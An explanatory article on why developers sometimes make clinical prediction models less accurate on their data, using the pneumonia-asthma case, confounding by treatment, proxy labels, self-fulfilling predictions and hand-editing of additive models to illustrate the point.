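# Deliberately making a model less accurate on its data to make its decisions safer

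## How can a model that is right about its data give dangerous advice?

A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to past records to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, such as a patient dying or a borrower repaying a loan. Developers usually prefer the model whose estimates best match records that were not used to fit it. But they sometimes deliberately make a model match the records less well, because it has learned a pattern that is present in the data but would hurt someone if acted on. Such a pattern is a *faithful association*, and a *correction* is any deliberate change that makes a model depart from one. The standard example comes from a medical project of the 1990s.

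### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, doctors and machine-learning researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia. Their Cost-Effective Health-Care project aimed to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). A doctor who was unsure about a patient would consult a model. Doctors would send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to the hospital.

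*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the larger of the project's two datasets, which covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 *features*, the facts a model may use, such as age, blood pressure or a history of asthma, and a *label*, the outcome the model has to predict, which here was death in hospital. *Training* means adjusting a model until its predictions fit the labels. The team trained its models on 9,847 patients and kept back the other 4,352 as a *held-out test set*, data from the same source used to measure how well each model did.

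One of the methods was a rule learner, a program that produces rules a person can read. A typical rule gave a low risk to patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. In a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana (2017), a computer scientist on the project, recalled that one night the program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

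Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule at the next meeting. The doctors said it was probably true of the data. Hospitals tended to admit asthmatic patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Their care was apparently so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

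The rule therefore described the records correctly, but following it would have been dangerous. A model that rates asthmatics as low risk recommends sending them home, without the treatment that made their risk low. The larger dataset could not reveal this danger because it contained only patients admitted to hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They saw no ethical way to get ideal data, since that would mean randomly assigning some severely ill people to home treatment. If the doctors' explanation is right, the assumption fails for asthmatics.

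The data cannot show whether intensive care explains why asthmatic patients survived, because none of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which made the case famous, nevertheless states the role of intensive care as fact. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers "suspect" asthmatic patients got care earlier, and this fits the evidence better. The project's own papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005 list asthma among the variables but do not report the rule, so the story of its discovery rests on later recollection. The pattern itself is better supported, because the 2015 paper found it again in the same records.

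### The choice of the less accurate model

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, which passes the features through layers of interacting weights, so nobody can read off how it uses any one of them. One of its rivals was logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The researchers compared the models by *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. The team still judged the network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

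The team worried not only about the asthma rule but about what else the network might have learned. They could correct the asthma rule once they knew about it. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern as a single weight, which anyone could set to zero or make positive, and the network could be fixed too, for example by retraining it without the asthmatic patients. But they had discovered the rule without looking for it, only because one of the other models happened to be readable. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an imaginary example of a rule they could have missed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and advised against admitting them, and no one could have seen this by looking at the network or its test score.

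The project probably gave up less accuracy than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Both figures come from its smaller dataset, which Cooper and colleagues used in 2005 to test the models on 686 patients. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when they trained it on all 1,601 training cases but 0.829 when they used only 800, and they suspected that their way of selecting variables caused the lower score. The rule learner, which people could read, scored 0.851 and the network 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. A readable model could therefore have been nearly as accurate as the network on this dataset.

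The smaller dataset also had a different label, "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and admission to intensive care for emergencies such as respiratory failure. Some of the asthmatics who went to intensive care would have counted as bad outcomes under that label, so the asthma pattern is a better fit for the larger dataset, where the label was death alone. The 2015 paper attributes the rule to one of the two datasets without saying which.

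On the larger dataset, the models barely differed. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared models by the death rate among patients predicted to survive, rather than by the AUC, because a doctor might wrongly send home the patients who would die. Across the range they examined, the rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Among the 30% of patients a model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died.

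Nothing in these papers shows that a corrected model ever guided the care of real patients. The 1997 paper proposes a trial in which only some doctors would have the model's advice. The 2005 paper, which uses old records, calls for the highest possible predictive performance, nearly the opposite of the lesson that made the project famous. It estimates that following the neural network could save about 1.5 billion dollars a year in the United States, assuming that every patient the network would send home would have fared the same there. Of the 394 test patients in that group, 132 had actually been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues do cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which doctors saw a mortality model's output and used fewer resources without harming anyone, but their account of it doesn't mention asthma or correcting a model. Researchers caught the asthma hazard on paper,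 which gives good reason to expect harm from an uncorrected model but doesn't measure the benefit of correcting it.

### The same pattern, twenty years later

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They used an *additive model*, which computes a patient's risk as a sum of separate terms, one for each feature and a few for pairs of features, so that a person can inspect every term. This readability did not make the predictions worse. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, higher than logistic regression (0.843) and two methods that are much harder to read, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849).

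The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones that the original team had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death. The authors suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted further investigation before anyone removed the terms. The old fear of unseen patterns therefore had some basis, although nobody checked whether the 1990s network had also learned these two. The chest pain finding is less clear because the 1997 list of variables calls the feature "pleuritic" chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that may be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If it is, a long medical history and quick access to doctors would not explain the finding.

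An additive model adds up its terms in *log odds*, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A death risk of 10.86% corresponds to odds of about 0.12 and log odds of about −2.1. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the model, in which asthma contributed −0.2. For a patient at average risk, this lowers the prediction from 10.9% to about 9.1%, which would hardly change anyone's treatment. But it is dangerous for patients near the cut-off for admission. If a hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 1%, it would admit a patient at 1.1% but send the same patient home if the asthma term lowered the prediction to 0.9%.

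### What the scores measure

*Accuracy* in the narrow sense is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, and it can be very misleading when an outcome is rare. In the larger test set 10.4% of patients died, so a model that predicts survival for everybody is 89.6% accurate. The rule learner of Ambrosino and colleagues reached its best accuracy, 89.9%, by calling almost everyone low risk, including 422 patients who died. The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. A version that met this standard called 1,521 patients low risk, of whom 15 died, but was only 44.6% accurate. The researchers produced it by telling the program to treat a missed death as 30 times worse than a needless admission, without making any correction. Even without any misleading pattern, the most accurate model was not the one doctors should have used.

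The AUC avoids this problem, but it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If a model doubled all its small probabilities, the AUC would stay the same. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of death, about 10 of them die. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient lives. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 10% adds 0.01 to the total if the patient lives and 0.81 if the patient dies.

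All of these scores compare predictions with recorded outcomes. None of them measures what would have happened to a patient under different treatment.

### True patterns, noise and faulty records

The 2015 model has other oddities besides asthma, and they need different remedies. Its predicted risk falls for patients over 100. There were very few patients of that age, and Caruana and colleagues suspected mild *overfitting*, where a model learns accidents of its training data. Such accidents do not recur in new patients, so removing them should leave the score on a held-out test set unchanged or improve it. The score on the training data may fall slightly. When Wang and colleagues flattened this dip in predicted risk, accuracy on a sample of 5,000 training patients fell by 0.0004. The dip may not be overfitting, however, since people who live past 100 may really be unusually robust. The asthma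 pattern is harder to attribute to the quirks of one method, because the rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model all found it, although all three used the project's own records.

Heart rate shows a different kind of fault. For 91% of the patients, the recorded rate was zero. The database stored a zero both when a value was normal and when nobody had noted one, so it contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. This is a data error, or at least a coding habit that can easily distort what a model learns, and developers should fix it in the records before retraining the model. They have no reason to expect a worse score if they repair both the training and test data, but the score may fall if they change only the model, because the test set still contains the fault.

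The data also had zeros for patients who had not taken blood urea nitrogen, a common blood test for kidney function, and the model gave those patients a lower risk. The zeros are false as measurements, but they still carry information about risk if doctors skip the test for people who look well.

When an association is faithful to the data, a developer should expect correcting it to lower the test score. The test patients came from the same hospitals in the same years as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them presumably received the same prompt care and also did well. Raising their predicted risk therefore makes the predictions for them less accurate, which lowers the score. For this reason, the test score doesn't show whether the correction was a mistake or whether the uncorrected model's advice is safe. Data from more patients at the same hospitals would help a developer tell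 a real pattern from chance, but it couldn't show whether the pattern is safe to act on, because that depends on the decision. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would do better to leave the asthma term unchanged.

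## When is an accurate prediction the wrong guide to a decision?

A doctor deciding whether to send a pneumonia patient home needs to know how likely the patient is to die if sent home. A model trained on hospital records instead estimates how often similar patients died under the care their doctors chose, and the usual test scores measure only the accuracy of that estimate.

A model trained in the ordinary way estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y, here death, among patients with features X under past practice. The doctor needs the *counterfactual risk*, P(Y if a | X), which is the probability of death if she takes a particular action a for this patient, such as treating him at home. The two are equal when the decision cannot affect the outcome. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can rely on an ordinary rain forecast, because umbrellas do not change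 the weather. A doctor's decision can affect whether the patient dies, so the two probabilities can differ.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in child welfare. Several American states are developing models to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The models learn from past cases to predict which families will come to the agency's attention again. If investigations help a certain kind of family, few of those families come to its attention again, and the model scores them as low risk. A worker who relies on the score may then decide not to investigate such a family, even though the risk was low because similar families had been investigated.

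### An invented cohort

A made-up example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 have asthma. Doctors give 900 of the asthmatics intensive care, and 45 of them (5%) die. The other 100 asthmatics don't get intensive care, and 30 of them (30%) die. In total, 75 of the 1,000 asthmatics (7.5%) die. The other 9,000 patients get ordinary hospital care, and 990 of them (11%) die.

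Suppose a model's only input is whether a patient has asthma. It gets the lowest possible Brier score on these patients by predicting each group's actual death rate, 7.5% for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. If the hospital admits only patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, it will send the asthmatics home. If they then die as often as the asthmatics who went without intensive care, 300 of them will die instead of 75.

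The 7.5% figure is a weighted average of a 5% risk among the 90% of patients who received the treatment the hospital would now withhold and a 30% risk among the 10% who did not (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%). This distortion is called *confounding by treatment*, and it arises because doctors treated the people in the data according to how ill they seemed.

A developer could correct the model to predict 30% for asthmatics. The hospital would then admit them, and if intensive care worked as well for all of them as it did for the 900, only 50 would die. But the corrected model does worse on both of the usual scores.

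| | Faithful model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for asthmatics | 7.5% | 30% |
| Hospital's decision | Send home | Admit |
| Brier score on past patients | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| AUC on past patients | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| Asthmatic deaths that follow | 300 | 50 |

The Brier score rises because predicting 30% for a group in which 7.5% died adds the square of the difference, about 0.051, to that group's average score. Asthmatics are a tenth of the patients, so the overall score rises by about 0.005. Both AUC values are close to 0.5 because 84% of the pairs being compared are ties, which count as half. Still, the correction turns a ranking slightly better than guessing into one slightly worse. Coston and colleagues warn that testing against recorded outcomes makes valid models of counterfactual risk look worse in this way.

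If someone could test both models on what would have happened without intensive care, their ranking would reverse, with the corrected model at an AUC of 0.576 and the faithful model at 0.424. But those outcomes are unknown for the 900 patients who were treated.

### Are the hundred typical?

The 30% comes from only 100 people. It holds for the other 900 only if they would have fared the same without intensive care, and doctors may have had reasons for treating the two groups differently. The figure is too low for the 900 if the 100 were passed over because they looked only mildly ill, and too high if they were too frail for intensive care. Coston and colleagues use the term exchangeability for the assumption that, among patients with the same recorded features, who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have done without it. No one can test this assumption with the data alone.

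*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the range of possible risks without any assumptions. Its width equals the share of people who did not get the action in question, which here is 90 percentage points. Thirty asthmatics died without intensive care, and anywhere from none to all of the 900 who had it might have died without it. The risk if none had received intensive care is therefore between 3% and 93%. Given these records, asthmatics could even be safer at home than the model predicts.

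However, a correction can lead to the right decision even when its number is wrong, because the decision to admit depends only on whether the risk without intensive care is above the hospital's 10% cut-off. For the asthmatics, it is above the cut-off if more than 90 of the 900 would have died without intensive care. With intensive care, 45 of them died. So a doctor who believes that intensive care prevents more than half of the deaths in this group has enough reason to admit them under the hospital's rule, whether the true risk is 15% or 30%.

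Even a correct counterfactual risk does not show who should get a scarce treatment, because that depends on how much the treatment lowers the risk. In the cohort, intensive care lowers an asthmatic's risk from 30% to 5%, but a patient whose risk is 30% with or without it would not benefit. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who has a high risk of death and cannot have a transplant, but it may be worth using for a patient with an equally high risk who has already had a transplant.

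*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that this focus on prediction helps explain why some accurate systems do not improve people's lives. It cites a randomised trial in which a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, but also an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect.

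### Labels that stand in for something else

A model can also mislead because its label measures the wrong thing. A *proxy label* is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one the decision is about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, since sick people generally cost more and insurance claims record costs well.

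The researchers had scores and medical records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where the programme selected patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this to barriers such as poverty and distrust, and to how doctors treat Black patients. The scores therefore understated Black patients' health needs relative to those of White patients, although the algorithm did not use race as a feature.

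The records also contained diagnoses, so the team trained new models on different labels and compared the 3% of patients each model scored highest. The model trained to predict total cost selected patients who accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. The model trained to predict chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of conditions, and 26.7% of them were Black, compared with 14.1% under the cost model. Anyone who judged the new model by how well it predicted cost would have thought the change was a mistake.

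The paper also estimates that closing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, based on illnesses in the year the algorithm was meant to predict. That information isn't available when a prediction is made, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve. A count of diagnosed conditions is itself a proxy for health, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If this affects Black patients more, the real gap in health is wider than the study found.

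The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Developers cannot fix the asthma pattern this way, because the pneumonia records don't show how the treated asthmatics would have done without treatment.

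The original cost forecasts would still suit an insurer setting next year's budget. Replacing them with forecasts of illness would make the budget less accurate without benefiting anyone. In the invented cohort, a hospital should expect 75 asthmatics to die next year if care is unchanged, but the corrected model would predict 300. Balcarcel and colleagues distinguish models that only estimate risk from models that inform treatment, and think the former may not need any causal reasoning. An organisation that uses a model for both purposes may therefore need two versions of it.

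### Labels that record unfairness or habit

Past discrimination can make a label inaccurate, or it can change the outcome that the label accurately records. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that a person's number of previous offences may reflect racial bias in policing. That number is again a proxy for offending, because police record more crime where they look harder for it. Employers who discriminate against disabled people can make it difficult for them to repay a loan, but a borrower who defaults has really defaulted. The pattern is therefore accurate for a lender who only wants to know who will repay, and a reason to depart from it would have to come from fairness.

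Even a record of deaths can reflect unequal care. *Rationing by Race* (Singh and Venkataramani, 2022) analysed 107,000 admissions to a large health system and found that as hospitals filled up, deaths rose among Black patients but not among White patients. A model trained on such records could learn to predict a higher risk of death for Black patients when a hospital is crowded. This prediction would direct help to patients who had previously gone without it if doctors gave extra attention to those at high risk, but it would take still more care away from them if doctors reserved scarce treatment for those likely to survive.

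Models also learn the habits of the people who keep the records. If the pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients without a blood urea test because doctors skipped it for people who looked well, that pattern holds only while doctors keep the habit. If a hospital starts skipping the test to save money, a missing result no longer reflects a doctor's judgement, and the model will predict low risk for patients nobody has judged to be well.

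### Predictions that come true because people act on them

When a hospital starts using a dangerous model, the model's predictions sometimes begin to fail, which can alert the hospital to the danger. If the hospital in the invented cohort followed the faithful model, asthmatics with a predicted risk of 7.5% would die at a rate of 30%, and the AUC would drop from 0.517 to 0.424. The hospital would see this only after 225 extra deaths. In other situations, the predictions never fail in this way, so the hospital gets no warning.

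van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model will keep a good AUC. Their setting is deliberately simple. There is one treatment, one outcome with two values, and one feature with two values, such as a fast-growing or a slow-growing tumour. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so that one group gets the treatment and the other does not. The mix of patients stays the same.

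The main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so a model trained on the centre's records predicts worse survival for patients who have them, and the centre stops treating these patients. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so these were the patients it helped, and the centre now gives it only to patients who don't benefit.

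In a hypothetical example, 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-tumour patients and 40% of the fast-tumour patients survive six months. Without it, the slow-tumour patients do just as well, but survival in the fast-tumour group falls to 20%. If the fast-tumour patients stop getting radiotherapy, 100 more people die, yet someone monitoring the model would see its AUC improve from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, which makes survivors easier to tell from non-survivors.

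The AUC can also rise when patients benefit. If the centre had previously treated no one and then began giving an effective treatment to the patients with the best prospects, those patients would do better and the gap between the groups would grow. To tell this case from a harmful one, one has to know whom doctors treated before. The AUC may also fall when patients benefit. If doctors start giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients whom nobody treated before, those patients do better, and the two groups' outcomes become more alike. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

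van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment never makes it less likely, the AUC cannot fall after deployment in their setting. This holds however accurate the model was to begin with. In simulations they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, and the assumption that doctors once treated everyone or no one excludes many real situations, including the asthma case. But the kind of decision they describe does exist: doctors use the Manchester score, a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

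Retraining can make the problem worse. In an illustration by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not get it and dies. After more such patients die without ECMO, developers retrain the model on their records, and it predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, but the hospital would never find out.

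*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) discusses a starker case, in which tests on a patient in a coma predict death or lasting unconsciousness, doctors withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The prediction counts as correct whether or not the patient would have recovered. Mertens stresses that it may in fact have been right, since the patient might have died anyway. But nobody can tell afterwards, so doctors never find out if they made a mistake.

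### Why good calibration can mean that nothing changed

Since the AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, calibration might seem a safer thing to monitor. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that it leads to a different problem. Take a model that was perfectly calibrated on past patients. After doctors start using it, the gap between the observed and the predicted rate in each group is

(change in the share of the group that gets treatment) × (effect of the treatment in that group).

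The model stays calibrated only if one of these two factors is zero, meaning that doctors treat the group as they did before or that the treatment makes no difference to it. In the radiotherapy example, the fast-tumour group goes from full treatment to none, and treatment raises its survival rate by 20 percentage points, so the model predicts 40% survival but only 20% survive. If the predictions had stayed correct, using the model would not have changed anyone's chance of survival.

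The proof assumes that each prediction applies to only one group of patients. In a model with many features, two kinds of patients could share the same predicted risk, and harm to one could cancel out benefit to the other. The model could then stay well calibrated even though outcomes had changed for both.

A corrected model can look inaccurate because doctors acted on its predictions. In the invented cohort, the corrected model predicts 30% for asthmatics, the hospital admits them, and 5% die. The prediction now looks six times too high, and the AUC is only 0.471, even though the model led to the right decision. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same problem with warnings of septic shock. When doctors respond in time and the patient's blood pressure does not fall, the warning looks like a false alarm. If a developer responded by retraining the asthma model on the new records, the predicted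 risk would drop to 5% and the hospital would start sending asthmatics home.

### A perfectly calibrated model and a wrong treatment

Whether a prediction does harm also depends on what its user believes about past treatment. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) uses the hypothetical example of a model that predicts that a cancer patient will live two more months. Given the same accurate prediction, a doctor might reasonably try a stronger treatment if the patients in the training data had little treatment, or switch to comfort care if they had the strongest treatment available.

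They then construct a case in which a perfectly calibrated model misleads a perfectly rational user. A patient's expected outcome, where higher is better, is x + e × t, where x is a known feature of the patient, t is the amount of treatment relative to some standard level, and e is the effect of each unit of treatment. In one world, past patients received on average one unit above the standard, and each unit raised the outcome by 1. In another, they received on average one unit below the standard, and each unit lowered the outcome by 1. The average of e × t is 1 in both worlds, so past patients had an average outcome of x + 1 in both. A model that predicts x + 1 is therefore perfectly calibrated in either world, and nobody could tell which world they were in from data on features and outcomes alone, however much they had.

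Suppose the first world is the real one, and a doctor sees a patient with x = 1. She can give one unit of treatment or none, and will give it if she expects a benefit of more than 0.5. Her initial best guess is that the benefit is 1, which is correct, so without the model she would treat. But she wrongly believes that past patients received one unit below the standard. The model predicts an outcome of 2. Given her belief, that means 2 = 1 + e × (−1), so e = −1. She concludes that the treatment is harmful and withholds it, and the patient's expected outcome is 1 instead of 2.

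Each step of her reasoning follows the rules of probability, and her only error is her belief about how doctors treated people in the past. The calculation assumes she is completely certain of that belief, which is extreme, but Nyberg and colleagues also simulated users with less rigid beliefs. They found that a mistaken belief about past treatment could still make decisions worse than using no model at all. When the user was wrong only about how well the treatment works, the predictions helped correct the error. These results come from simple simulated worlds and idealised users, so they do not show how often real doctors are misled in this way.

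In the constructed case, telling the doctor how much treatment past patients received would fix the problem. She would then solve 2 = 1 + e × 1, conclude that the treatment helps, and give it. In the invented cohort, a doctor who knew that nine in ten asthmatics had received intensive care could interpret the 7.5% just as safely, but a hospital that applied the 10% cut-off automatically would still send asthmatics home.

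## How is an additive model edited by hand?

Correcting the model in the invented cohort meant raising its prediction for asthmatics from 7.5% to 30%. A developer can do this in an additive model by changing one number, because each feature has its own term. A correction made this way after training is called an *edit*.

The formula for an additive model with pairs is

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj).

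E[y] is the predicted probability of the outcome, and g converts it into log odds. The *intercept*, β0, is a constant included in every prediction. Each fj is a *shape function*, a curve that turns the value of one feature, such as age, into a contribution to the total. Each fij does the same for a pair of features. The total, including the intercept, is the patient's *risk score*. A risk score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of 0 means 50%.

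### How the model learns its curves

All the edited models described below are Explainable Boosting Machines, a modern type of additive model. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) explains how a program trains one. The program first gives every case the same risk score, the log odds of the outcome in the training data, and calculates how far each prediction is from the recorded outcome. It then uses only one feature to fit a small decision tree to these errors. The tree splits the feature's range into two or three parts, such as ages under 50, 50 to 75 and over 75, and gives each part a number that would reduce the errors.

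The program adds a small fraction of that number, such as 1%, to the risk scores, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next feature. After going through all the features, it starts again. Hsiao and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds but stopped training once 50 rounds had brought no improvement on a separate set of cases. Because each step is so small, the order of the features hardly matters.

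Every tree uses a single feature, so the program can add up all the trees for age and get one curve with many small steps. These single-feature curves make the model readable. Ordinary boosted trees mix several features in each tree, and nobody can separate their effects afterwards. Once the curves are finished, the program finds the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining errors and adds them. The pneumonia model that Wang and colleagues edited had ten pairs.

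The program then *centres* each curve by shifting it until its average contribution across the training cases is zero, and adjusts the intercept to compensate. Without centring, a curve's height would be arbitrary, since adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from the intercept leaves every prediction the same.

The invented cohort shows why centring matters for editing. A centred model of those 10,000 patients has an intercept of −2.13 and one term, which adds −0.38 for patients with asthma and +0.04 for everyone else. Their risk scores are −2.51 and −2.09, which correspond to the faithful model's 7.5% and 11% probabilities of dying. If a developer sets both contributions to zero, every patient gets a score of −2.13, or a probability of 10.6%. The average risk score stays the same because the deleted term averaged zero. The average probability falls slightly, from 10.65% to 10.59%,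 because probabilities do not rise in proportion to log odds. If the term had not been centred and had averaged 1, deleting it would have lowered the average risk score by 1, cutting the odds of dying by about 46% for patients with asthma and 65% for everyone else.

### The editing operations

Wang and colleagues built a free program, GAM Changer, that lets people edit additive models in a web browser without writing code. The user sees one shape function at a time as a graph, selects part of it with the mouse and clicks a button to edit it.

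The simplest operation, *deleting*, sets the selected contributions to zero, but it is easy to delete too few. If the developer of the cohort model deletes only the −0.38 for asthma and leaves the +0.04 for everyone else, the model still predicts a slightly lower risk for asthmatics (10.6%) than for other patients (11%). Deleting is also a mild correction, since 10.6% is barely above the hospital's 10% cut-off for admission. To predict 30% for asthmatics, the developer would have to raise their contribution to about +1.29, and developers can rarely get a trustworthy target from real hospital records.

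*Levelling* gives the selected part of a curve the same height as the point next to it. *Interpolating* draws a straight line between the two ends of the selection. If the ends contribute 0.1 and 0.4, two equally spaced steps between them become 0.2 and 0.3, whatever they were before.

The user can also make part of a curve *monotone*, so that it only rises or only falls. GAM Changer does this with *isotonic regression*, which finds the rising (or falling) curve closest to the original. It measures closeness by squaring the change at each step of the curve, multiplying by the number of cases there, and adding up the results.

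Suppose risk should rise with temperature, but one step of the curve contributes 0.5 and the next only 0.3. There are 10 cases in the first step and 30 in the second. Isotonic regression replaces both values with their weighted average, (10 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.35. The sum of squared changes, weighted by cases, is 10 × 0.15² + 30 × 0.05² = 0.30. Lowering the first step to 0.3 would have given 0.40, and raising the second to 0.5 would have given 1.20. If an earlier step with 20 cases contributed 0.4, it would be higher than the new 0.35, and the method would pool all three steps at about 0.37. It leaves the remaining steps unchanged if they are already in order.

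Pooling keeps the average contribution the same, so it lowers some patients' risk scores and raises others'. For the 10 patients in the example, the contribution drops from 0.5 to 0.35. A doctor who is mainly afraid of missing ill patients might prefer to raise the second step to 0.5, even though this departs further from the data.

GAM Changer has some protection against careless edits. After each change, it recalculates accuracy and AUC for all cases, for the affected cases or for a subgroup such as women. It also lists the features in which the affected cases differ most from the rest. Users can undo any edit and write down their reasons for it, and they must confirm every edit before saving the model.

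### The pneumonia edits

Wang and colleagues used the program on a new version of the additive model for the 14,199 pneumonia patients. This version had an AUC of 0.853. A machine-learning researcher made the edits while discussing them on a video call with a physician and two other researchers.

Wang and colleagues first levelled the dip in predicted risk after age 100. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 training patients they had loaded. Two of these patients had survived but were now wrongly flagged as high risk, which accounts for the whole 0.0004 fall in accuracy. Wang and colleagues consider the fall negligible and expect the edited model to do better on new patients. They could be right, but testing this would require patients the model wasn't trained on. The program also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women, so an error in this edit would mostly affect women.

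Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that a random forest and a boosted-tree model learned the same dip, so the dip is less likely to have come from one training method. But all three models learned it from the same few very old patients.

The second edit smoothed a sudden jump in the predicted chance of death, which rose by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. Ageing is gradual, and the researchers worried that people just below the jump would miss out on care, so they interpolated the curve from 81 to 87.

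Finally, they removed asthma's contribution by changing it from −0.2 to 0. They called this conservative, since one could argue that asthmatics should have an above-average risk, and said that further experiments were needed to determine whether the model required more adjustment. They do not report how the asthma edit, the best-known correction, affected the model's accuracy or AUC.

Accuracy would probably have shown little anyway, because it changes only when an edit switches a patient's prediction between death and survival, and most edits do that for few patients. Wang and colleagues accept that scores for the whole dataset are not very sensitive to small edits. They want people to judge an edited model by how it performs in its intended use.

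### The sepsis model and the physician's reasons

The second medical model was meant to recognise children who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It used the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital, including seven measurements, such as temperature, and 83 keywords from the stated reason for the visit. Its AUC was 0.865. The label was whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so the model learned to predict whom doctors treated, which is a proxy for who had sepsis.

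This time a physician on the team made the edits. The temperature curve was roughly U-shaped, as the physician expected, because both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. But the curve also had a peak at 96°F. There is no medical reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician interpolated across the peak.

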